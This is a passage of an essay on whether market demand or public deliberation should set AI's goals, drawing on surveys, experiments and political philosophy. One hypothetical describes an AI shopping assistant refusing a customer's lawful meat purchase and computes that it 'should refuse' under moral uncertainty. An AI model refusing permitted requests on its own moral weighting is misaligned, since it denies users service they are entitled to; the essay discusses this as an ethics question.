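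AI markets fail to meet several of these conditions. That alone would not have worried Hayek, who thought that markets probably never adjust perfectly and that economists were judging them by a misleading standard. He thought markets only had to use scattered knowledge better than a planner would. A critic therefore has to show that demand misrepresents what people want in some large and systematic way.

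Hayek's argument for markets depends on prices, which suggests that demand may mislead when a product is free. Most people who use a chatbot pay nothing for it, so its developer learns about them from totals such as daily users, which a few staff compile from hundreds of millions of different situations. Those totals are more like the statistics Hayek distrusted than like market prices. They omit what a teacher knows about how pupils use a maths tutor, and Hayek wanted the "man on the spot" to make decisions that depend on such knowledge.

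### What would people accept to give up chatbots?

When a product is free, revenue also doesn't measure most of what its users gain. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $50 to her has a surplus of $30, and all of the value a free user gets is surplus.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated this surplus for the United States. In March 2026 they surveyed 2,000 adults who use generative AI and kept 1,908 responses after checking the data. They asked respondents whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The question was hypothetical, so nobody gave up the tools or received the money.

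More people accept as the offer rises, so the answers trace a curve showing what share of users would keep AI at each price. Half would accept $11.48, which is the median valuation. The mean is the area under the curve up to $500, and it comes to $124.50. Multiplying the mean by the estimated number of adult users and by twelve months gives

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 ≈ $172.3 billion a year

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a value of $183 billion for July 2026, up 58% from the $116 billion the same method produced for July 2025. Individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, so the most recent growth came from new users.

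For comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue from these tools in 2025. Users seem to keep most of the value, so a critic who looks only at company accounts or only at harms will underestimate what the market has delivered.

But the total depends heavily on a minority of users. With the median in place of the mean, the sum becomes

$11.48 × 115.33 million × 12 ≈ $15.9 billion a year

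which is less than a tenth as much. The mean is the right figure for a total, because a total should include the people who care most. The median is a better guide to the typical user, and it suggests that half of all users would give up every chatbot for a month for about the price of lunch. At the other extreme, 12% turned down even $500. Counting each of them at exactly $500 adds 0.12 × 500 = $60 to the mean, or nearly half of it. Some of these people might have held out for thousands, in which case the true total is higher. On the other hand, it costs nothing to refuse imaginary money, so the total could also be lower.

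Adding up dollar values could therefore favour different aims for AI than a vote would. A vote counts every user once, while the surplus estimate gives one person who refuses $500 more weight than forty people who would each accept $11.48. This extra weight is arguably a strength of markets, since some people need a thing far more than others and a simple vote doesn't measure the difference.

The survey also somewhat supports OpenAI's claim that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. Frequency of use predicted valuations better than anything else the researchers measured. Regular users' median valuation was $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users', while a paid subscription added only $2.90. But someone who depends on a chatbot would also want a lot of money to give it up, and the researchers acknowledge that their estimate leaves out effects such as "digital addiction".

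More importantly for choosing aims, the survey compares having AI tools with having none. A pupil might demand $200 to give up an AI tutor that hands out answers, yet prefer one that taught her the subject if it were for sale. A high surplus is good evidence that people are glad to have AI, but it can't show that developers have given it the right purpose.

### Whose money counts

Any measure in money mixes how much people want something with how much money they have. Suppose a cleaner who earns $25,000 a year would accept $20 to give up her chatbot for a month, and a lawyer who earns $150,000 would accept $100. The lawyer then adds five times as much to total consumer surplus. But economists often assume that the good an extra dollar does a person is inversely proportional to their income. On that assumption, the cleaner's gain is 20/25,000, or 0.00080, and the lawyer's is 100/150,000, or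 0.00067, so the chatbot does more for the cleaner.

In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, income was only weakly related to valuation, so rich users do not dominate the $172 billion. Income matters more when a company decides what to build. If 1,000 wealthy families would each pay $100 a month for an AI tutor that prepares children for entrance exams, and 10,000 poor families would each pay $5 for one that teaches basic reading, the first tutor would bring in $100,000 a month and the second $50,000. A company that reads this demand correctly would build the first if both cost the same to make.

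Many economists would respond that a government should give the poorer families more money and let them choose, because families know better than officials whether they need a reading tutor. That reply addresses differences in income, but more money would not help when people buy a product only because their neighbours have it.

### A product that people would pay to switch off

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who are not party to a purchase. Pollution is the standard example. Some products harm people who don't use them, because everyone else's social life has moved onto the product. If being left out is bad enough, they will join too. The result is a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product because others do, though they would rather it did not exist.

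Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for such traps among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users to put a value on going four weeks without the app in three situations. In the first, the student would leave while everyone else stayed. In the second, the researchers would also offer the other participating students at the university money to leave. In the third, the student would choose whether all the participants, including the student, should leave together.

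The stakes were real, unlike those in the chatbot survey. The researchers told students that a computer would generate an offer, and that a student selected for the study would receive it only if his or her earlier answers implied acceptance. Someone who exaggerated would risk missing a deal worth taking. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages:

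| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users want for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users want when others also get an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| What users and non-users together would pay for everyone to leave | $43 | $9 |

The fall from $55 to $39 is an ordinary network effect, since an app is less useful when fewer friends are on it. More surprisingly, the average user, who wants $55 to give up TikTok, would also pay $24 to have it gone from campus. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the app on campus.

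These answers can be perfectly consistent. Suppose a student's well-being, in dollars, depends on what she and the others do:

| Situation | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| She uses TikTok and so do the others | 5 |
| She stays off TikTok while the others use it | −50 |
| Nobody uses TikTok | 29 |

While the others are on TikTok, access is worth 5 − (−50) = $55 to her. If everyone could leave together, she would gain 29 − 5 = $24. The three values are invented to fit the averages, and only the differences between them matter. A student with these values can end up in the trap without any weakness of will. She joins because she is better off on TikTok than off it while the others use it. Every other student reasons the same way, so each gets $5 instead of the $29 they would get if they all stayed off.

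TikTok counts her as a daily user, and economists who measure consumer surplus in the usual way would record a $55 gain for her. They compare using the app with being the only person who doesn't, when the relevant alternative is a campus without it. The error is $29 − (−$50) = $79, the harm that other people's use does to someone who stays away.

The researchers asked users who wished the apps did not exist why they kept using them. Fear of missing out was the most common main reason, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. The researchers also ran the same experiment with navigation apps, to check that students did not just dislike technology companies in general. Students put a clearly positive value on having navigation apps exist, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

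The dollar figures warrant caution. In the working paper *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) report that only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. People who love an app are probably less willing to risk losing it, and the researchers say this selection "severely limits" what they can conclude about the average student. Still, 39% of the Instagram users who declined said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The result for Instagram non-users is based on only 25 people.

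Students' answers also depended on the question. Among TikTok users, 60% put a negative value on its presence for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some people may like the idea of a month off with all their friends but hate to lose the app for good. Some of the researchers also have a stake in the idea, because they founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media.

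Still, the experiment shows how a company can increase demand without improving its product, by making life worse for people who stay away. TikTok, for example, hides comments from anyone without an account. Such a change would raise the number of daily users just as a real improvement would. The trap may also be hard to undo. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) reports that even a tax equal to the harm each user causes may fail, because one person's departure barely changes the size of the network.

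### Parents who buy AI tools they would ban

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked each person about giving up AI while everybody else kept it, the kind of question that produced the $55. If people value chatbots partly because their colleagues or classmates have them, the $172 billion is too high as a measure of what society gains from AI. Nearly half the people in that survey used AI at work, where such pressure is plausible.

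The best evidence on whether AI creates this kind of pressure comes from parents. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, PNAS, 2026) reports experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. According to the working paper, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60, for their child's education. The researchers then drew a random sum of money. Parents whose stated value exceeded the sum got the subscription and the others got the money, which gave parents a reason to state their true value.

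Each parent did this for four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their area already used AI. The average parent would pay $1.83 more for every ten-percentage-point rise in use. Between the lowest and highest scenarios, the amount rose by more than 60%, or about $11, according to *AI for homework* (2026) by ECONtribute, a research cluster that took part in the study.

The researchers also warned a random half of the parents about the fall in later maths scores that Bastani and colleagues had found among pupils with an ordinary chatbot. All the parents in this first experiment had already read that AI improves writing and language work while pupils are using it. The warning had three measurable results:

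- Parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, by 0.44 standard deviations.
- The amount they would pay barely changed.
- The share who would prefer that no student could use AI rose from 44% to 57%.

The warning changed support for a ban but not demand, because a parent who believes the warning has little reason to act on it alone. If she did, her child would compete without help against classmates who have it. When the researchers repeated the experiment without mentioning the short-term benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more, but its effect was still small compared with that of other teenagers' use.

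Social pressure is a likelier explanation for the $1.83 than the simpler one, that parents take other people's use of AI as a sign of quality. The researchers told some parents that 40% of local teenagers used AI and others that 80% did. The higher figure did not significantly change how good parents thought the AI was, or whether they wanted a ban. Only about a fifth of the parents who let their child use AI while favouring a ban mentioned the fear of falling behind when asked why, but this was still the most common reason, and the researchers regard a fifth as a minimum.

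The evidence for a trap is weaker here than for TikTok, because the parents only answered a survey question about a ban and did not have to say what they would pay for one. Pressure to keep up can also do good, because parents who bought an effective AI tutor out of anxiety would help it spread faster. Demand misleads when parents buy a tool they expect to damage something they care about. In the main experiment, 77.6% of parents agreed that AI would help their child now but were worried about its long-term impact.

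Parents could buy an unrestricted chatbot for one child or say that they wanted no AI for any child, but they may have preferred something else to both. No parent can buy a classroom in which everyone uses a guarded tutor like the one that Bastani and colleagues tested. A school could choose such a tutor for the whole class, and the researchers suggest this kind of coordinated adoption.

### What people do and what they would choose on reflection

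Demand can mislead even when a choice affects only the person making it. A considered preference is what a person wants after learning about a question and thinking it over, but people often act on impulse. Someone may watch videos until two in the morning and regret it at breakfast. Economists traditionally trust what she did over what she says she wanted, because saying something takes little effort and people like to describe themselves as more serious than they are. But if a company trains a system on what she watches, the system will help her watch more.

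*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how far these two kinds of preference differ on Twitter, now called X. Twitter ranked posts by predicting how each user would respond to them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected, for each person, the first ten posts the ranking system had selected and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

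The posts the system selected were 0.47 standard deviations angrier and 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the reader's political opponents. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Yet users did not prefer the political posts the system picked for them. Earlier randomised experiments at Twitter had found that this kind of ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, which was the company's usual measure of success.

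The comparison is a good one because the same people judged both sets of posts and had chosen to follow the accounts in the second set. This lets the researchers separate the effect of the ranking system from users' own taste in accounts. However, the finding about preferences concerns only political posts and does not show that users disliked the system as a whole. A quick yes or no after reading a post is also far from a considered preference.

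Asking people what they want can also cause problems. The researchers built a third timeline from the posts each user said they valued. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the user's existing views. A society may have good reason to hope that people hear from other sides, even if they sincerely want to hear only from their own.

There is also evidence that people use social media more than they would like. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report a field experiment suggesting that addiction drives about one-third of social media use. If so, total time spent is a bad measure of what people want, though it still has some value because addiction doesn't explain the other two-thirds.

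The evidence on chatbots is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers tracked loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

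The study can't establish that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation, so they can draw some conclusions about the effects of each kind, but participants chose how long to talk. Lonely people may have more time for a chatbot, or more need of one. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, experimenters would have to assign some people to use a chatbot a lot and others to use it a little.

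The correlation still matters when a company treats daily use as a business metric. Usage figures would look the same whether chatbots make some people lonelier or give lonely people the comfort they came for, so the company would count the harm as success along with the benefit. The sum these people would want for giving up the chatbot might also be the same in both cases.

### Wants that sellers help to create

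In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers in a rich country increasingly create the wants they satisfy, both by advertising and by selling goods that the buyers' neighbours then want too. He called this the dependence effect. If it is strong, people's desire for a product can't justify making more of it, because they might not have wanted it had nobody made it.

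A company that sells an AI companion app could be creating the demand it meets. Few people wanted a nightly conversation with a chatbot before one was available. The company can offer the conversation, train the chatbot to be good at it, send a notification when the user stays away, and then cite the user's loyalty as proof of a need. On Galbraith's view, that loyalty proves little, and less money goes to goods that nobody advertises, such as schools and parks.

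Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that we learn almost every want beyond food, shelter and sex from other people. Nobody is born wanting to hear a string quartet or read a novel, and composers and novelists do their best to create the demand, but that doesn't make music and literature unimportant. He also argued that a producer can influence tastes but can't determine them, because many others are trying to influence the same people. Hayek doubted that a society has many shared ends of its own that could replace consumers' wants.

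Hayek is right that a want can be valuable whatever its origin. The companion app's users may have discovered something that makes their lives better. His second point is less certain for AI because it depends on many competing influences. A novelist writes the same book for everyone and competes with many other writers, whereas a chatbot or ranking system can adapt to each user repeatedly. A small number of companies also run the largest of these systems.

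*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) extends the worry from what people buy to what a society aims for. It points out that nobody formally chooses humanity's broadest goals, which emerge as billions of people argue with, persuade and imitate one another. For most of history, this happened through conversation, the press, trade and slow-moving institutions. Now ranking systems and generative models increasingly determine which ideas reach people. If companies build these systems to maximise engagement, the ideas that spread may be ones that few people would endorse on reflection, and a society's goals can drift without anyone having argued for the change.

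In a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues with roughly 5,000 users of X, switching on the algorithmic feed moved users towards more conservative political positions and led them to follow more right-wing accounts. The shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed, plausibly because they kept following the new accounts. The effects of a temporary change in ranking would then look like the users' own choices.

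This is good evidence that a feed can change political attitudes, but evidence from one platform in one year shows little about how far AI shapes a whole society's goals. Television and newspapers also changed what people wanted, and they too had few owners. If Chin and colleagues are right, the problem affects voting as well as markets, because people vote partly on the attitudes they form on these feeds. A government that asked voters what AI should be for would then get answers that the same companies had helped to shape.

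## Should the public set AI's goals?

Market demand can mislead developers about what people want, but voters can be wrong too, and a majority can impose its wishes on everyone else. The faults of market metrics are therefore not enough to determine who should set AI's goals. A defender of public goal-setting has to explain why people are entitled to a say and which decisions that covers.

Calls for "democratic AI" often run three claims together:

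- The public should set limits, for example by banning AI tutors from selling data about pupils.
- The public should rank aims, for example by deciding that teaching weak readers matters more than coaching strong pupils for exams.
- The public should direct what gets built, for example by paying a company to make a reading tutor, or ordering it to.

A country can adopt one of these without the others. It can ban the sale of pupils' data without taking a position on reading, and its legislature can pay for a reading tutor without agreeing on a general order of priorities.

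### Power over users

One argument for a public say starts from the power that developers have over users. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine what it would take for this argument to work. They ask whether moral experts or the people affected should write the rules that constrain an AI system. The case for the people affected goes roughly as follows:

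1. Whoever writes an AI system's rules can stop its users from doing what they want.
2. Stopping people from acting as they wish needs a justification.
3. Nobody can justify the rules by proving them correct, because reasonable people disagree about right and wrong, and about whether there is a correct answer at all.
4. Giving everyone affected a say would justify the rules, and experts have no other justification to offer.
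5. So everyone affected should have a say.

Suppose an AI shopping assistant refuses to buy meat. It doesn't tell the customer what to do, but she can't get it to do what she wants. Steingrüber and Baum write that if this is coercion, the people who wrote the rule are coercing her, much as an abusive partner can coerce someone by controlling her bank account.

Every premise in the case for letting the public set AI's goals may need more defence than it usually gets. A vote assumes that everybody should count equally, and some of the people affected might reasonably reject that. The vote would then need its own justification before it could justify any goals for AI. But parliaments face the same difficulty, and few people conclude that a company should make the laws instead. A more practical worry is that people who disagree deeply may accept too few common rules to regulate an AI system properly.

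Experts may also have a justification of their own. Some philosophers propose that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should weigh each theory by how likely they think it is, then choose the option with the highest total:

score of an option = Σ (probability of a theory × value of the option on that theory)

Suppose the experts give a 70% probability to a theory on which buying the meat is worth +10, and 30% to one on which it is worth −40. Refusing is worth 0 on both. Buying has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so under this method the assistant should refuse, even though the experts think the purchase is probably fine. This may not satisfy the customer, who could accept the arithmetic and still ask why the experts' probabilities should decide what she buys.

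### People who never chose the product

A second argument concerns people who are not users:

1. People should have a say in decisions that could seriously harm them.
2. AI products can seriously harm people who are not customers.
3. A market gives a say only to customers.
4. So a market alone denies some people a say that they should have.

Market metrics can miss harm to people who aren't a product's customers. For example, students who stay off TikTok can still lose part of their social life to it. Similarly, when a bank uses AI to assess a loan applicant, the bank is the customer, and it may be happy with a system that wrongly turns her down.

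The first premise has to refer to serious harm, because almost every decision affects somebody. A new bakery takes customers from an existing one, but few people think the existing bakery's owner should get a vote on whether the new one opens. Someone has to decide which effects count. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that the principles for weighing users' claims against society's should come from a fair process of public deliberation. A good assistant would then respond to both sets of claims, in line with principles that the society actively endorses.

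### A metric is already a choice of values

The political philosopher Michael Sandel has long argued that people who try to keep moral questions out of public decisions end up answering them anyway, without scrutiny. Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal apply this to AI in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Markets turn questions of value into questions of price, they write, and AI developers turn them into questions of optimisation. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

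1. Developers have to train and judge an AI system by some measure.
2. Every measure favours some aims over others.
3. When people treat the measure as a technical matter, nobody has to defend those aims in public.
4. Aims that shape a society's common life should have a public defence.
5. So developers' choice of measure should be open to public argument.

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of paid work, fits this well. Choosing sectors by their share of GDP sounds neutral, but it left out school teachers.

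Economics can't settle what belongs in such a measure. Sandel (2013), in *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning*, calls economics a poor guide to whether a market should allocate a particular good. In a conversation with the economist Daron Acemoglu, *Reclaiming Democracy From the Market* (Sandel and Acemoglu, 2026), he gives the example of the chemistry teacher in the television series *Breaking Bad*, who gets rich by making drugs. Nobody would say that the teacher's contribution to society rose with his income. Sandel also contrasts the freedom to choose between products with civic freedom, which requires a "meaningful say in shaping the forces that govern our collective life".

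Acemoglu agrees that the market is an imperfect guide but fears that the taste of intellectual elites would replace it. Governments subsidise opera, whose audience is mostly wealthy and well educated, but not heavy metal. Sandel answers that citizens should be the judges, and certainly not intellectuals alone. But elected governments also subsidise opera, so elections don't fully protect against elite taste. A ministry that ranked the uses of AI might well favour museum guides over video games.

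The argument's conclusion also doesn't establish that the public should have control. A novelist's choice of subject reflects her values too, and readers may criticise it, but they don't get to vote on it. Sandel's point is a reason to make OpenAI defend its choice of metrics, but taking that choice away from OpenAI requires a further reason, such as the company's power over people who can't avoid its products.

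### The common good as a political question

In *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, Coeckelbergh (2025) argues that even if everyone agrees AI should serve the common good, that agreement settles very little. As with fairness, people who accept security or a clean environment as common goods still disagree about what these require of AI, which communities should benefit, and how much future generations should count. In Coeckelbergh's view, citizens still have to work out the answers through political argument, and any answer should stay open to challenge.

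Coeckelbergh sees a democratic deficit when companies and officials go straight from a vague ideal to code or legal text without public argument. His examples include the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act in December 2023, which a small number of representatives conducted without citizens. He draws on the republican tradition in political theory, which holds that citizens should contribute to the common good as well as benefit from it. He therefore wants them to experiment with AI, learn about it at school, and help decide its uses.

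Engineers, however, can't wait for a debate that never ends. They have to choose a reward signal now, so Coeckelbergh's argument works best when some procedure produces a provisional decision that people can reopen later. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that fair procedures help to manage disagreement over whose objectives count but leave other sources of misalignment. Even if a country voted fairly for good teaching, its engineers would still face the technical problem of finding a proxy for it.

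### How much these arguments support

The three arguments for a public say support the three claims to different degrees:

| Argument | Set limits | Rank aims | Direct what gets built |
|---|---|---|---|
| People under a power should have a say in it | Yes, for systems they can't avoid | Yes, for systems they can't avoid | No |
| AI can harm people who are not customers | Yes | Only where preventing one harm worsens another | Only where limits can't remove the harm |
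| A metric is a choice of values | Not by itself | Supports public debate, not a binding vote | Only for public spending |

None of them shows that a government may order a private company to build a reading tutor. Public spending is different, because a government that buys AI for its schools has to choose what the AI is for, and taxpayers can reasonably ask for a say in that choice. Unequal income is a better reason for public direction. Where demand from wealthy families leads a company to build the exam coach, public money could pay for the reading tutor as well.

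### Hayek and Oakeshott on common ends

Friedrich Hayek defended prices for the way markets use scattered knowledge, but he also had a moral objection to common goals. *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought* (Hayek, 1968) distinguishes values, which are lasting, general views about which kinds of conduct are right, from ends, which are the particular results that someone wants at a given time. He argued that members of a large, free society can share values but not "a will on concrete ends".

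Hayek distinguished an organisation, such as a firm or a household, which serves purposes its organiser chose, from a market as a whole, which has no purpose because nobody made it for one. People can therefore use a market for conflicting aims. He argued that if a government tried to make the whole market serve a single ranking of goals, it would force people to serve purposes they don't share.

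The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott made a similar distinction, and Hayek matched his own terms to Oakeshott's. In what Oakeshott called civil association, people live under common laws and pursue their own purposes. They are not "partners or colleagues in an enterprise with a common purpose to pursue" (quoted in Liberty Fund, 2024). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* compares the laws of such a state to hedges, which keep travellers on the road without determining their destination. People can freely join an enterprise and leave it if they come to reject its purpose, but they can't easily leave a state. A state with one overriding purpose therefore forces everyone who disagrees with that purpose to serve it.

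This is an argument against ranking aims and directing what gets built, but it is compatible with many general limits. Barry Bozeman's survey offers some support for it, since Americans agreed much more about public values than about specific cases.

In Hayek's terms, an AI model belongs with organisations rather than markets, because a company designs it, writes its specification and chooses its reward signals. If the state doesn't choose the model's purpose, the developer still does. Hayek could reply that many developers with different purposes together form an order that has no purpose of its own. That seems right as long as there are many developers and people can switch between them.

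Neither Oakeshott nor Hayek wanted a state that only enforces rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Oakeshott thought every real state mixes civil association with common enterprises. It adds that civil laws may remedy "public bads" such as poverty, epidemics and air pollution, and that the public concern can include schools and hospitals. Hayek accepted government help outside the market for people who can't earn a minimum income. Much of this is compatible with a publicly funded reading tutor, but not with a national plan that made every developer serve one list of priorities.

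Hayek's practical warning may matter more. He predicted that legislators who go beyond general rules will soon serve vested interests, and AI companies already spend millions on lobbying. Officials can also misuse the power to direct AI. *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that campaigns against heavy regulation, gives an example. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company objected to the use of AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This is a good reason to fear officials who can punish a developer for limiting how its AI is used, but it is a weaker objection to public limits, because a legislature could have put the same two restrictions into law.

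### Himmelreich against "democratizing AI"

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, has a narrower target than the title suggests. He opposes the call for more people to take a direct part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He makes five objections:

1. The call rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't answer to any demand for legitimacy.
2. It is redundant, because it overlaps with existing ways of governing.
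3. Participation uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
4. It is morally short-sighted, so it creates popular oversights and new moral problems.
5. It is the wrong response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that motivate it.

The argument from power is meant to answer the first objection. It succeeds for an AI system that decides whether someone gets a loan or a school place, but probably fails for a photo editor. The strength of the second objection depends on how well existing institutions work. Legislatures can regulate chatbots, but no public body had a say in how much weight the GPT-4o update gave to users' approval.

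The third objection is harder to dismiss, because a consultation on every AI product would exhaust the people who took part and would probably favour those with free time. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that companies would find democratic processes much cheaper than reacting to regulation, a forced reorganisation or a loss of public trust. That may persuade companies, but Himmelreich is concerned about injustice rather than their costs. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, share his worry that participation could be expensive and burdensome. They propose indirect democratic oversight instead, and note that people might be able to contest an AI system's decisions more directly than a bureaucracy's.

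Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight common arguments against democratising AI seem plausible but rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

Himmelreich wants the administrative and executive parts of government to become more democratic, and does not conclude that companies should be left to choose AI's goals. He says the question is more about how to democratise AI than whether to. His objections therefore count against mass participation as a method, but leave open whether a legislature or an accountable regulator should set limits, rank aims or direct spending.

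### What voters know

Few voters understand how developers train AI models, so one might expect them to choose badly. Defenders of democracy sometimes answer with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose there are two options, one of which is correct, and each of n voters (an odd number) independently picks it with probability p. The probability that the majority is right is

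P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is 0.55, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. But if p is 0.45, these figures fall to 16% and less than 0.1%. A large electorate magnifies a shared error as readily as a shared insight.

Voters who use the same feeds don't judge independently either. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could use the theorem too, by voting among themselves. They also see a tension in relying on it, because it applies only to questions that have a correct answer, while the case for democracy began from doubt about whether moral questions have one.

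Choosing AI's aims requires different knowledge from choosing its methods. A parent doesn't need to understand reinforcement learning to want her daughter to learn algebra rather than open an app every day. Experts can then work out how to train for that and report the trade-offs. The division isn't perfect, because people often change their aims when they learn the trade-offs. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public input, at least for some uses, but leave open who should decide what. Experts have a much stronger claim to direct the technical work than to rank aims.

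### Who would get outvoted

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything that gets built. If the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, they will probably lose the vote. Masley supports a democracy that gives people with very different beliefs some control and some vetoes, and objects to one that looks for the majority's values and imposes them on everybody. He writes that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily, and that a majority that dislikes chatbots shouldn't be able to take them away.

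Masley also thinks many people who want democratic AI would dislike the result, because a model with the median American's views would be unsure about evolution and generally more conservative than they are. He quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, on an ethics board of nine outsiders that Google set up. One member, the president of a conservative think tank, had made remarks about gay and transgender people that many found offensive. Campaigners objected, members resigned, and the board collapsed within about a week.

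Sandel, who has called for politics with more moral content, faces a similar challenge. An interviewer in Noema's *The Vulnerability Of The Liberal Neutral State* (2026) asks whether Donald Trump's movement has supplied that content. Anyone who wants the public to give AI a moral purpose has to consider what purpose their opponents would choose after winning an election.

Democracies usually protect minorities by putting some rights beyond the reach of an ordinary majority. Those rights are limits set by the public, so the danger to minorities is a reason for public limits as well as a reason to distrust public rankings. Markets serve some minorities well, since a company can profit from a product that most people hate, but they do little for a small group with little money.

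Masley accepts public control over very large risks, comparing it to having a say in whether one's neighbours have nuclear weapons. He is suspicious of claims about smaller harms to others, and thinks that people exaggerate the damage from data centres because they disapprove of AI. He offers little evidence of that motive, but his caution is reasonable. Almost any activity annoys somebody, so a limit justified by harm to others needs evidence of the harm.

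### Which public?

ChatGPT's users live in countries with very different laws and customs. If Americans voted on its goals, they would also be choosing for students in India. A worldwide vote would let the largest countries outvote the rest.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral differences, rather than to identify the true moral principles. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) discusses the related hope of a "global overlapping consensus", in which people with different worldviews accept the same principles, possibly for different reasons. Such a consensus might support a ban on helping terrorists, but it is unlikely to settle whether reading tutors should come before cancer research.

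A single ranking for a worldwide model therefore seems unachievable. The objection hardly applies to a school system choosing its own tutor, because that system already has a public. Coeckelbergh similarly says that people can seek the common good at several levels, from a local community to all of humanity.

### Could users choose for themselves?

If people disagree about values, developers could offer many AI systems with different values. Steingrüber and Baum take this possibility seriously because it weakens the argument from power. A customer whose assistant won't buy meat can use another assistant or go to the shop. As long as that is easy, she is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. She loses that choice when one assistant becomes the standard way to shop.

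For many uses, letting users choose seems clearly better than a public decision. Nobody needs a national policy on whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle, or whether it should write sonnets. Users can also change their minds the next day, which is much harder after a vote. But user choice has several gaps.

The people affected by an AI system often don't choose it. Employers choose hiring software, banks choose credit models, and schools choose AI tutors. A rejected applicant can't switch to a system that better reflects her values.

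Sometimes one person's choice of AI model harms other people. A terrorist would pick the model with the fewest limits, so a wider range of models would help him. Choices that look harmless can also leave people worse off when they are competing with each other. Many parents in the experiments on AI for education would have preferred that no student could use it, and having more chatbots to choose from wouldn't have given them that option.

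Most people will probably keep the settings they start with, so whoever chooses the defaults still shapes the behaviour of millions. *Democratic AI is Possible* includes influential defaults among the controversial decisions that democratic processes could help with. Variety can also be superficial, since ten AI tutors with different names may all use the same company's model and data centres, and so behave in similar ways.

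Finally, somebody has to keep alternative AI systems available. Steingrüber and Baum suggest preventing any single system from becoming the standard for a given purpose, with safeguards against monopolies and against systems that are too alike. Competition law and rules that let users take their data to a rival could do some of this. Adopting such measures is a collective decision, so a society that wants to leave AI's values to individual users first has to set some limits on the companies that serve them.

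When users can choose AI tools for themselves, there is little reason for the public to rank AI's aims in general, but it still has to decide on shared defaults, infrastructure and harm to others. A family can pick an AI maths tutor that fits its own idea of good teaching, while a state school that buys one tutor for a whole class has to pick an idea of good teaching for every pupil.

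## Can goals be set before anyone knows what a technology will do?

A school system has to decide what it wants from an AI tutor before it knows what the tutor will do to its pupils. If it waits for the evidence, teachers will have built their lessons around the tools they already use, and change will be harder. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem for technologies in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

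### The motor car in 1908

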